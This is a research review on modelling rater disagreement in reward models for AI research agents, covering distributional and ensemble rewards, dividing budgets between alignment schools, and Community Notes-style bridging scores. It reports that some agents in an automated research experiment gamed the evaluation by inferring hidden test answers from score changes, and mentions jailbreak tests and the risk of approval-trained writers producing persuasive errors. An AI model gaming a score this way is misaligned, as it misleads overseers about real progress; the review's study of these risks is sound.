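P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If A leads by 1 point and both papers have a standard deviation of 1, A wins 76% of the time. If A is more divisive, with a standard deviation of 3, the same lead wins only 62% of the time. Training uses the same kind of loss as an ordinary reward model.

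The categorical version has a fixed set of evenly spaced scores and predicts the probability of each one. A's chance of winning is the chance that a score drawn from A's probabilities is higher than one drawn from B's, with ties counting as half. It can represent a paper that some raters love and others hate, which a bell curve can't. In the example pool, it could give the benchmark experiment a 50% chance of 4 points, a 30% chance of 2 and a 20% chance of 1, and give the mixed paper a 100% chance of 3. It would then correctly predict an even split between them.

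To measure how much hidden disagreement a dataset contains, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the explained variance:

r² = variance of papers' average scores / (that variance + average variance within a paper's scores)

If all the raters agree, r² is 1. In the example pool, the papers' averages have a variance of 0.29 and the scores for each paper have an average variance of 0.96, so r² is 0.23, which means more than three quarters of the variation comes from who is rating.

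They tested this measure on comparisons of chatbot answers. For half of the data, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The models were not given any information about which instruction the raters had followed.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
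| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, but r² values are comparable only within one version, because the categorical version's r² for harmlessness alone was the same as the other version's r² for the mixture. A low r² can also result from careless raters rather than rival schools, since both make scores vary.

### What cautious scoring would reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to make a reward model more cautious. They collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the mixed data did so 25% of the time. The categorical model did so 32% of the time when it ranked answers by their average score, but only 13% of the time when it ranked each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores.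 It judged helpfulness just as accurately either way.

Caution makes sense for a chatbot, because an answer that some raters think dangerous is usually worth avoiding, but it is harder to justify for research. In the example pool, the 10th-percentile score is 3 for the mixed paper, 2 for the circuit study, and 1 for both the benchmark experiment and the theorem. A cautious agent would therefore write mixed papers and avoid anything that a school ranks last. At the 90th percentile, the mixed paper would still get 3, but the other three would get 4. The choice of percentile therefore affects the research agenda as much as the choice of raters does.

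The predicted spreads may also be unreliable. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all predicted comparisons unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale of either. They add two yes-or-no labels for each output, in effect asking whether it is acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose "acceptable" means a score above 0 and "good" a score above 1. If 84% of raters call an output acceptable and 50% call it good, the fitted bell curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

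In Fang and colleagues' tests on datasets with split votes, the mean-and-variance model performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The version with extra labels was usually more accurate and held up better when a chatbot was trained against it, but other AI models supplied those labels, so some of the gain may come from the additional judges.

A developer might instead want the agent's output to reproduce the whole spread of opinion. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) identifies a problem with using GRPO for this. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each output with others the agent wrote for the same prompt. When the reward is for matching a spread of opinions, GRPO pushes the agent towards the majority's answer, and larger groups of outputs don't remove the bias. The paper gives a corrected formula. Without it, training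 could remove a small school's views from the agent's output even if the reward represents them accurately.

### A small ensemble that matches every split

A weighted ensemble uses several complete reward functions to represent disagreement among raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the reward functions that score one output higher equals the share of raters who prefer that output. The paper measures the error as the squared difference between this weight and this share, averaged over pairs.

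Raters in the example pool split 5 to 5 between the benchmark experiment and the mixed paper. A single reward that must pick a winner predicts that 100% of raters will prefer the same one, when the true share is 50%, so its squared error is 0.25. Its average squared error over all six pairs is at least 0.12. Three rewards that copy the three schools' rankings, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, match every split exactly.

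An ensemble can be small even if the pool is large. Suppose a developer draws k raters at random and weights each one's reward by 1/k. On a pair where a share p of the pool prefers the first paper, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five rewards would be enough for an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points, even in a pool of a million. Halpern and colleagues prove more generally that an error of ε needs only on the order of 1/ε rewards.

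But finding the right rewards can be difficult, because nobody observes a rater's complete reward function. Even if we know exactly how the raters split on every pair, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP.

A perfectly calibrated ensemble can also be badly wrong about the raters. This invented pool has the same split as the example pool on all six pairs:

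| Raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mixed | Circuit | Theorem | Benchmark |
| 2 | Benchmark | Circuit | Theorem | Mixed |
| 2 | Benchmark | Mixed | Theorem | Circuit |
| 2 | Mixed | Circuit | Benchmark | Theorem |
| 1 | Benchmark | Mixed | Circuit | Theorem |
| 1 | Circuit | Mixed | Benchmark | Theorem |

None of these six rankings puts the theorem first, although a fifth of the real raters like theorems best. A developer who fitted an ensemble to the example pool's splits could end up with these rankings, and agents trained on them would write no theorems. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't determine which output people would choose from a larger set. Asking each rater to pick a favourite from all four papers would rule out this ensemble, as would recording who made each comparison.

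### Removing extreme rewards

An ensemble might contain a reward that almost every rater would reject. To find these outliers, Halpern and colleagues measure how often a reward disagrees with a randomly chosen rater about a random pair. They prove that a developer can remove the rewards that disagree much more often than the best single reward does, with a limited loss of calibration.

For research ratings, deleting rankings that disagree with raters too often could remove a school. In the example pool, the empirical ranking disagrees with a random rater 32% of the time, the lowest possible rate, and the theorists' ranking 62% of the time. A cut-off of twice the lowest rate, 64%, would narrowly keep the theorists' ranking. In a pool of seven empirical raters, two interpretability researchers and one theorist, the lowest rate is 18%, so the cut-off is 36%. The interpretability ranking disagrees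 42% of the time and the theorist's 72%, so the rule would delete both and leave only the empirical school.

### Training an ensemble

Halpern and colleagues' training method builds the ensemble one reward at a time. It fits the first reward to the observed vote shares, fits the next to whatever error remains, readjusts all the weights, and repeats. In tests on four datasets of AI-written text, ensembles of two to four rewards had lower error than any single reward that always picks a winner could achieve. The improvement tapered off at around six rewards. The rewards in each ensemble also ranked new answers differently from each other.

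That standard is easy to meet, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts percentages too. With the scores fitted earlier to the example pool, its average squared error is only about 0.003. An ensemble's advantage is that each of its rewards can train a different agent. Halpern and colleagues didn't train such agents, but instead used each reward to pick from 100 ready-made answers.

### Two attempts with scientists' ratings

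The largest test of separate reward models for research divides them by field of science. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists who had recently posted preprints to rate AI-written hypotheses based on their own papers. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Bao and colleagues then trained one reward model on all fields together and a separate one on each field, and tested how often each model picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated higher.

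| Field | Novelty: own model / general | Feasibility: own model / general | Probability of being true: own model / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | **68.6%** / 63.1% | **62.1%** / 56.7% | **67.2%** / 64.2% |
| Social science | **64.3%** / 62.8% | 62.2% / 62.2% | **66.8%** / 63.6% |
| Medicine | **66.5%** / 62.2% | 59.6% / **66.0%** | 65.5% / **68.5%** |
| Chemistry | 60.0% / **62.8%** | 47.6% / **59.1%** | 62.0% / **67.7%** |

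Bao and colleagues conclude that separate models capture a field's taste when there is enough data, while a general model is sometimes better when data are scarce. Chemistry, which supplied only 3% of the preprints, fits this explanation well, but medicine fits it less well because it supplied more than twice as many as social science. The study can't show how rival schools would behave, because scientists in different fields rated different hypotheses.

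*TIGER* trained a reward model and an agent for each of five raters: two PhD researchers and three AI models. Every rater scored the same 2,000 research ideas, so the study could test each reward model on the other raters' preferences. The model trained on the first researcher's ratings predicted that researcher's preferences 76.6% of the time, and the model trained on the second researcher's ratings did almost as well, at 74.7%. On the second researcher's preferences, the second researcher's model scored 80.0% and the first's scored 74.6%. The models learned some individual taste, but most of what they learned applied to both researchers.

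Each researcher then compared ideas from their own agent with ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One preferred their own agent's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, which could easily be luck. The evidence from the AI raters is stronger. In all six tests, an AI rater preferred the agent trained on its own ratings to one trained on another AI rater's ratings, and the rival agent won at most 37% of the comparisons. The human researchers didn't take part in that test, so nobody yet knows whether people would notice the difference.

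### What separation costs

Separate models have fewer ratings to learn from. If a pool supplies 1,000 comparisons and the theorists made 200 of them, the random error in the theorists' model is about 2.2 times what it would be with all 1,000. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) found that tying each model in an ensemble to one rater helped when every rater had supplied many labels. This method did worse than drawing labels at random from the whole pool when 670 raters had patchy coverage, and also when there were only three raters. A pool of ten alignment researchers could have both patchy coverage and too few raters.

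*PAFO* (2026) reduces the need for data by training one model on everyone's ratings, then training a copy further on each minority group's ratings. This is probably the most practical option for a small school. But if the school has few ratings of its own, its model will probably keep the majority's preferences, and the developer may not notice.

Separate models may also use different scales. Multiplying all the theorists' scores by ten would not change their ranking of papers, but their scores would dominate a sum. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore adjusts each judge's average and spread on a separate set of outputs before combining scores. This makes the numbers comparable, though it can't show whether one school cares more than another.

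Finally, someone still has to choose the weights, whether these are seats on a jury, shares of the computing budget for an ensemble of agents, or a rule for turning several scores into one for a single agent. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) argues that the field has little guidance on which disagreements are productive and whose perspectives to preserve. Postponing the choice has an advantage, because a developer who keeps only pooled scores can't recover each school's scores later.

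### Whether separate rewards preserve error

A critic could object that disagreement is often just error, which pooling would help remove. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which argues for preserving disagreement about hate speech, concedes that a 2–1 split could mean only that one person misread the post. If two of ten raters miss a data leak in an experiment, a calibrated ensemble gives 20% of its weight to reward models that score the flawed experiment as good. An agent trained on one of those reward models would learn to write more experiments like it.

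Separation also shields each agent from other schools' criticism. Suppose only interpretability researchers can spot a certain flaw in behavioural experiments. Their low ratings would lower a pooled reward for papers with that flaw, but an agent trained only on the empirical school's ratings would never be penalised for it. Each school's reward model would also reproduce its members' bias towards their own work. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt AI-written ideas that resembled their own, even after accounting for how novel, feasible and probable they thought the ideas were.

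This objection applies to questions of fact more than to questions about which problems matter. A developer could therefore use raters from all the schools to check every agent's work for the same errors, and keep separate rewards only for importance. *TIGER* similarly combined each rater's own reward model with a shared AI judge that penalised unsupported claims, infeasible plans and other faults. One of the AI raters preferred the full system's ideas to those of a version without the shared judge in 69 of 76 comparisons, and to those of a version without the personal reward model in only 51 of 76.

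## Dividing research effort between schools

A developer with a separate reward model for each school can give each school its own research agents and computing power instead of combining the models' scores. The schools then don't have to agree about what good research is, and the developer only has to decide each school's share of the budget.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains why it can be a mistake to put all research effort into the agenda most likely to succeed. In Kitcher's fable, chemists can look for the structure of an important molecule by X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models. They all use X-rays because they agree that method is more promising, and they never find the structure because only model building would have worked. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have had a better chance if a few had built models.

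### Working out the best split

Suppose a developer is considering two agendas, A and B, and thinks there is a 60% chance that A is the right one, a 30% chance that B is, and a 10% chance that neither is. If an agenda is right and gets a share c of the budget, it succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−3c). Returns therefore diminish: half the budget gives the right agenda a 78% chance, and the other half adds only 17 points. If A gets c and B gets the rest,

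chance of success = 0.6 × (1 − exp(−3c)) + 0.3 × (1 − exp(−3(1 − c)))

At the best split, a little more money would do equally well in either agenda:

0.6 × exp(−3c) = 0.3 × exp(−3(1 − c))

This gives c = (3 + ln 2)/6, or about 0.62. Splitting the effort 62 to 38 succeeds 71% of the time, compared with 57% for putting it all into A. Kitcher derived the same formula for dividing scientists between two methods.

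The developer would arrive at the same split by spending the money gradually. It should start with A, but each failure makes A look less likely to be right. Once it has spent 23% of the budget on A without success, the two agendas are equally likely to be right, at 43% each. It should then divide the remaining 77% equally between them, which gives B about 38% of the total.

B should get some money as long as its chance of being right is above 3%, a twentieth of A's. The best split also depends on the size of the budget. With a third of the money, it would be 85 to 15 in A's favour, and with a sixth, A should get everything. With about three times the money, the split would be nearly even, because A would soon have more than it could use well. Cheap AI labour makes a budget go further, so it is a reason to fund more agendas.

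If returns don't diminish, the developer should give A the whole budget. For example, if the right agenda's chance of success equals its share of the budget, funding only A gives a 60% chance of success, while the 62 to 38 split gives 48%. An agenda may also need a minimum share to achieve anything. If that minimum is 40% for each agenda, the 62 to 38 split wastes B's share and has a 51% chance of success, so the developer should move to 60 to 40, which brings the chance back to 71%. If each agenda needs more than half the budget, the developer should fund only A.

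The calculation also assumes that the agendas are rivals, but one may need the other. A new training method might be safe to use only if interpretability researchers can check what it did to the model. If alignment requires both agendas to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability 1 − exp(−3c), an even split has a 60% chance of success and funding only one has no chance. Anthropic gives another example, suggesting that better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones could help train agents to evaluate research that is hard to verify.

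### What models of scientific communities add

Human scientists mostly choose their own projects, so philosophers have asked what would lead them to spread out across methods. Kitcher suggests that ambition would, because if everyone on the winning method has an equal chance of a prize, some people will prefer a less promising method with fewer competitors. In the example above, such prize-seekers would split about 80 to 20 between the two methods and succeed 68% of the time. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first allocates effort efficiently when a second success adds little. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that this defence relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate.

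In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) found that the models of Kitcher and Strevens fail when scientists know less about what others are doing. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project. When the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, they divided themselves well between the two. As they saw less of what others were doing, most moved to the easier project, and eventually nobody worked on the harder one.

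A developer avoids this problem because it assigns the agents and knows what they are all working on. It can also move a thousand agents at once, which helps when an agenda needs a minimum scale and no single researcher would gain by switching. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that moving human scientists between methods is difficult in practice. Moving AI agents should be much easier, although a new school's reward model still needs human raters.

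Kitcher also assumes that all the scientists share a goal and can recognise a correct answer. These assumptions are more troubling for alignment, because rival schools may not share a goal, and a developer could fund the right agenda without realising that it had succeeded. Muldoon and Weisberg add that an approach like the phlogiston theory of burning never had any chance of working, so a figure such as 60% can only be somebody's subjective estimate.

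Another model allows for researchers who don't know in advance which approaches are good. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, placed simulated scientists on a landscape where each location is a research approach and its height is how important the approach's findings would be. "Followers" move towards the best approaches others have tried nearby, while "mavericks" avoid approaches that anyone has tried. A group of 400 followers explored 17% of the important approaches in 1,000 rounds, while 400 mavericks explored 90% in 200 rounds. Adding 10 mavericks to the 400 followers raised their figure to 28%.

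Those results are weaker than they look. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found programming errors in two of the three search strategies. The third type of scientist, who ignored everyone else, was supposed to keep moving across flat ground but stood still 98% of the time. Ten of these scientists took an average of 6,075 rounds to find both peaks, while ten who wandered at random until they reached a slope took 249. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argues that the original model implies everyone should be a maverick only because of implausible modelling choices. Thoma's alternative model does show a benefit from mixing explorers and followers, subject to one restriction.

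Communication among researchers can also destroy the diversity of their approaches. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in their stomachs, but he had used a stain that shows them poorly. Most researchers then gave up the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) describes the philosopher Kevin Zollman's simulations of this kind of mistake. Simulated scientists who heard from only two colleagues reached the truth more often than those who all heard from each other, because one misleading result was less likely to sway everyone. But when fully connected groups of ten reached the truth, they did so about five times faster.

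*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) replies that limiting communication helps mainly with hard problems, where good data are scarce and withholding them is especially wasteful. The diversity also has to be temporary, because it does a community little good if the community never settles on the better theory.

### Nine agents with different starting points

An experiment at Anthropic in April 2026 suggests that AI agents can share all their findings and still pursue different ideas, provided they have different starting points. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and posted their findings to a shared forum. Their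 score was the fraction of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time that cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Each agent in this team started with a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine had no assigned directions. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and measured how evenly each team's agents were spread across them. The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. This team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though Anthropic reports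 that it still scored almost three times as high as the humans.

The same convergence appeared when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Self-training dominated that pool too, and further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the convergence but did not eliminate it. Bowkis and colleagues expect research agents to make correlated errors because they share weights and training data. If every school's agents are copies of one model, giving each school its own budget may therefore produce less diversity than it seems to.

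The experiment compared only one team of each kind, and the starting directions were different approaches to a single problem, not rival views of what alignment is. The methods discovered also varied in how well they transferred. The best method closed 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best closed 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no significant improvement.

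Wen and colleagues suggest that research may need diversity more than taste, since agents can try many ideas and keep what works. The choice of raters would then matter less, but only if there is a score that shows what worked. A developer who has to rely on raters doesn't have such a score.

### Rules for setting the shares

The table applies several rules to the example of agendas A and B.

| Rule | Split (A to B) | Chance of success |
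|---|---|---|
| Best split | 62 to 38 | 71.1% |
| In proportion to each agenda's chance of being right | 67 to 33 | 70.8% |
| Equal shares | 50 to 50 | 69.9% |
| In proportion to raters, if 8 of 10 favour A | 80 to 20 | 68.1% |
| Everything on A | 100 to 0 | 57.0% |
| In proportion to raters, if 2 of 10 favour A | 20 to 80 | 54.3% |

Funding schools in proportion to their number of raters works well only if the larger school is the more promising one. It also gives each school a reason to recruit more raters.

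Equal shares do nearly as well as the best allocation here, but they depend on how many schools there are. Three schools would get a third of the budget each. If the interpretability researchers then declared themselves two schools, one seeking a complete account of a network and the other practical tools, each of the four schools would get a quarter, and the interpretability researchers would have half the budget. The developer could require a new school to show that its members' ratings differ from those of the old one. Shares based on forecasts give schools less reason to split, because the two halves of an agenda should also divide its chance of being right.

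Someone has to forecast the probabilities, and each school will probably favour its own agenda. Bowkis and colleagues count dividing resources between research directions among the important tasks that people are systematically bad at judging. Splitting the budget limits the damage from a wrong forecast somewhat. If the developer has mixed up the two agendas and B really has the 60% chance, the 62 to 38 split still succeeds 66% of the time, compared with 29% for spending everything on A.

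Adaptive rules change the shares as results arrive. Statisticians study them as "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which a gambler must learn which machine pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. One simple rule is to fund the agenda with the best record 90% of the time and a randomly chosen one the other 10%.

A rule based only on scores can abandon an agenda too soon. Wen and colleagues give the example of an idea that fails because its training run became unstable. An automatic search might drop the whole direction, whereas an agent that reads the logs could fix the settings and try again. Cheating can also inflate scores. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching how the score changed. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but an automatic rule would have given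 those agents more computing power.

### Putting the schools' scores on one scale

Fixed shares don't require the schools to score on a common scale, because each agent tries to raise only its own school's score. An adaptive rule requires a common scale if it moves money towards the school whose agents are scoring best. In this invented example, each school scores five reference papers and one new paper written by its own agents.

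| School | Reference papers | New paper | By range | By variance | By rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7 | **0.83** | 1.00 | 80% |
| Theory | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 7 | 0.70 | **1.25** | 80% |

Range normalisation measures where the new paper falls between the worst and best reference papers, and it favours the empirical school. Variance normalisation measures how many standard deviations the new paper is above the reference papers' average, and it favours the theorists. Rank normalisation counts how many reference papers the new paper beats, and it gives a tie.

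A school could manipulate all three. If the theorists lowered one of their scores from 0 to −20, their new paper's range score would rise from 0.70 to 0.90. If they instead gave their best reference paper a 2, the reference scores would be so close together that the new paper's variance score would jump from 1.25 to 8.25. Ranks are harder to exploit, since the theorists can at most move the new paper to the top, for a score of 100%. But ranks don't show how much better one paper is than another, so a breakthrough may score no higher than a small improvement.

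The developer could prevent much of this by mixing the reference papers with new ones and not telling raters which are which. Even when raters score honestly, their scores measure only how well the agents please their own school. A school with generous raters would gain money without being any closer to solving alignment. It would be safer to base budget changes on evidence that several schools accept, such as whether results replicate.

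A guaranteed minimum share, or floor, limits the damage from a bad forecast or a misleading score. Suppose the developer gives A an 85% chance of being right and B 5%. The best split is then 97 to 3, which gives an 81% chance of success. A 20% floor for B would lower that chance by about 1 percentage point. But if each agenda really has a 45% chance of being right, the floor raises the chance of success from 46% to 61%. Floors also make it more tempting to declare new schools, and five schools with 20% floors would leave the developer nothing to allocate.

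## Rewarding work that rival schools both endorse

A developer could train one agent to write papers that rival schools both approve of, instead of giving each school its own agents. The reward would be a bridging score, which is high only when people who usually disagree both approve.

Suppose a pool of raters is 80% empirical researchers and 20% theorists. Suppose also that 90% of the empirical researchers and 10% of the theorists approve of Paper A, while 60% of each school approve of Paper B.

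| Score | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole pool that approves | **0.74** | 0.60 |
| Average of the two schools' approval rates | 0.50 | **0.60** |
| Product of the two schools' approval rates | 0.09 | **0.36** |

Paper A scores higher if every rater counts equally, and paper B scores higher if the developer averages or multiplies the schools' approval rates. A majority vote would approve both papers. If an agent starts out writing both papers equally often and the drift penalty β is 0.1, training on the pooled share leads it to write paper A 80% of the time. Training on the average of the two schools' rates leads it to write paper B 73% of the time, and training on their product raises that to 94%.

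A paper can get a high bridging score without being a compromise. If an agent's paper reports a bug in a popular deception benchmark, empirical researchers will want to fix it, and theorists may see it as more proof that benchmarks are misleading. Both will probably welcome the paper, though neither has moved towards the other's view. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) likewise stress that people can approve of the same thing while disagreeing about the substance. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count, by contrast, favours compromises.

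Averaging the schools' approval rates penalizes a paper less for one school's disapproval than multiplying them does. If all the empirical researchers but only 30% of the theorists approved a paper, it would beat paper B on the average (0.65) but lose to it on the product (0.30).

In Polis, an open-source program for public consultations, participants vote on each other's comments, and the program sorts the participants into two to five groups by how they voted. It multiplies the groups' approval rates to get a comment's "group-informed consensus", so the result depends on how many groups it finds. Suppose 80% of empirical researchers and 40% of theorists approve paper C, for a product of 0.32, just below paper B's 0.36. If the program splits the empirical school into two groups with the same opinions, that school's approval counts twice, and paper C wins by 0.26 to 0.22.

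### How Community Notes calculates its score

Community Notes is a programme on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its bridging score is high enough. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the programme's original name, give the formula:

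predicted rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's intercept + (rater's factor × note's factor)

Here μ is the general mean, and a rater's leniency is how much more generously they rate than others do. The factors represent viewpoints as numbers, which an algorithm infers from the ratings. In practice, raters with negative factors usually lean left and those with positive factors usually lean right. If the rater's and the note's factors have the same sign, their product is positive and the formula predicts a higher rating. The intercept is the approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains, and it serves as the note's score.

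For papers A and B, assume that empirical researchers have a factor of +1, theorists have a factor of −1, and μ and everyone's leniency are zero. Paper A then needs an intercept of 0.50 and a factor of 0.40, which give 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 for empirical researchers and 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 for theorists. Paper B needs an intercept of 0.60 and a factor of zero. The intercepts equal the averages in the table, and the sizes of the schools make no difference.

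The algorithm also penalises large intercepts and factors, which matters most when only one school has rated a paper. Suppose 90% of empirical researchers approve a paper that no theorist has read. Any intercept and factor that add up to 0.90 would fit these ratings. The 2022 version penalised the square of the intercept five times as heavily as the square of the factor, so the total penalty is smallest with an intercept of 0.15 and a factor of 0.75. In effect, the algorithm attributes most of one school's approval to its viewpoint until the other school agrees.

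In 2022, Twitter showed a note if its intercept was at least 0.40 and marked it unhelpful if the intercept was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. The intercept excludes the general mean, so these thresholds can't be compared with the 0.50 and 0.60 above. A note originally needed at least five ratings to get either result, but by June 2026 it effectively needed ten before X would show it.

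The original algorithm used a single factor, because adding a second reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. One factor may be enough for American politics, but it would cause trouble in alignment research, where the three schools don't necessarily lie along one line. In a pool of ten empirical researchers, ten interpretability researchers and one theorist, the factor would mostly separate the two large schools, and a paper could score well despite the theorist's objections.

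The algorithm also ran twice, and after the first run it dropped raters who had agreed with fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts. Together with other quality checks, this removed about half of all raters. A theorist who often objected to papers the other schools liked could lose their vote this way.

### Evidence from Birdwatch

Wojcik and colleagues tested the score by showing Twitter users misleading posts with or without a note. In December 2021, they compared notes chosen by bridging with notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. People who saw a supermajority note were 22% less likely to agree with the post, while those who saw a bridging note were 41% less likely. The bridging notes also seemed more helpful than the baselines to Democrats, by about 3 percentage points, and to Republicans, by about 10.

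In a larger survey the following April, notes chosen by bridging reduced agreement with the posts by only 26%. The December result may have been inflated because the researchers used that survey to choose their algorithm, and the April survey included notes that scored too low for Twitter to show. Both surveys used only a few dozen notes. In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts.

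These results show that bridging can select persuasive notes, but persuasiveness is only good if the notes are accurate. One study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines found that 97% were entirely accurate. Ovadya and Thorburn are cautious about extending such results to other areas. They call cross-group approval a promising signal of accuracy and good faith, but say the evidence that it works is still limited.

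### AI writers that learn from the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the score as a reward for AI systems that write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would respond to a draft, and the developer would combine the predictions into an expected intercept. To reward research this way, a developer could take the predictions from the reward models it may already have for each school.

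X now runs an AI writer for Community Notes that is trained on community ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) operate the system and describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One of its two writing models was specially trained on what people had found helpful. A separate trained model predicts whether a draft will succeed and blocks weak ones. After publication, another model tracks a note's ratings and can delete the note after only three. In June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed, while using only 22% of the ratings.

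This is strong evidence that an AI system can learn to win approval across political divides. It is less clear how much the training on ratings contributed, because Miller and colleagues report results for the whole system, including its filters. Their figures also measure approval, not accuracy. Li and colleagues had warned that a writer trained on approval might learn to produce polished, persuasive notes that are wrong, and that better research skills could make the problem worse by helping it find evidence for nearly any claim.

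A language model can do well even without such training. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, prompted existing models to write 1,614 notes and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. For a rater with factor f, the fitted advantage was

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

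This advantage falls to zero at about 0.55 on the right and −1 on the left, and is negative beyond those points. The AI notes were therefore more popular on average with the left, the centre and the right, but probably not with the most committed raters on either side. If alignment researchers hold their views as firmly as those raters do, broad approval will be harder to get.

Raters also praised the AI notes for their sources and neutral language, but were more likely to say that a note wasn't needed when it was written by AI than by a human. On posts with both kinds of note, an average of 37% of critical ratings of AI notes included this reason, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI writer sometimes corrected jokes or personal opinions. A research agent could similarly write careful papers about questions that don't matter, and a score for execution alone would not reveal the problem.

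### Why most notes never win approval

Most notes never reach the threshold. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) also studied collaborative notes, which an AI model drafts and then revises after raters make suggestions.

| Study | Human notes shown | AI notes shown | Collaborative notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18.0% | 13.1% | Not studied |
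| De and colleagues, February to May 2026 | 9.0% | 14.1% | 1.8% |

The studies differ on whether human or AI notes do better, perhaps because of timing. Li and Bakker could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. The algorithm's penalties then lowered their scores. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 to 0.18.

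Many notes fail because too few people rate them, not because the two sides disagree. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters, compared with 23 for human notes. Even so, about 80% of human notes with enough ratings or a verdict remained undecided, while 10.4% were rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful.

An alignment project would have a much worse shortage. In a pool of ten researchers, a ten-rating minimum would require everyone to read every paper, whereas Baig and colleagues had four researchers judge each proposal. A developer who knew the raters' schools could manage with fewer ratings by comparing the schools' approval rates directly instead of inferring each rater's factor. The developer should also train the agent on the score itself, because an agent rewarded only for passing the threshold would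 earn nothing for most of its papers and learn little about which failures came close.

### Organised voting and vetoes

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a community note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. Raters found the note helpful within about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its Telegram channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. The appeal may not have caused this, since ordinary ratings can also change a note's status, but Columbia Journalism Review found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and a similar one.

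Bridging makes it harder for a single group to promote a note, because the algorithm attributes one-sided support to viewpoint. But it also makes it easier for a single group to block one. If all the theorists in the 80/20 pool rejected paper B, its share of the whole pool would fall only from 0.60 to 0.48, while its average across the schools would fall from 0.60 to 0.30. Its product would fall to zero, so a fifth of the raters could veto any paper under that rule. A small school might need that power to stop a large school from ignoring it, but could also use it to bargain for papers it likes.

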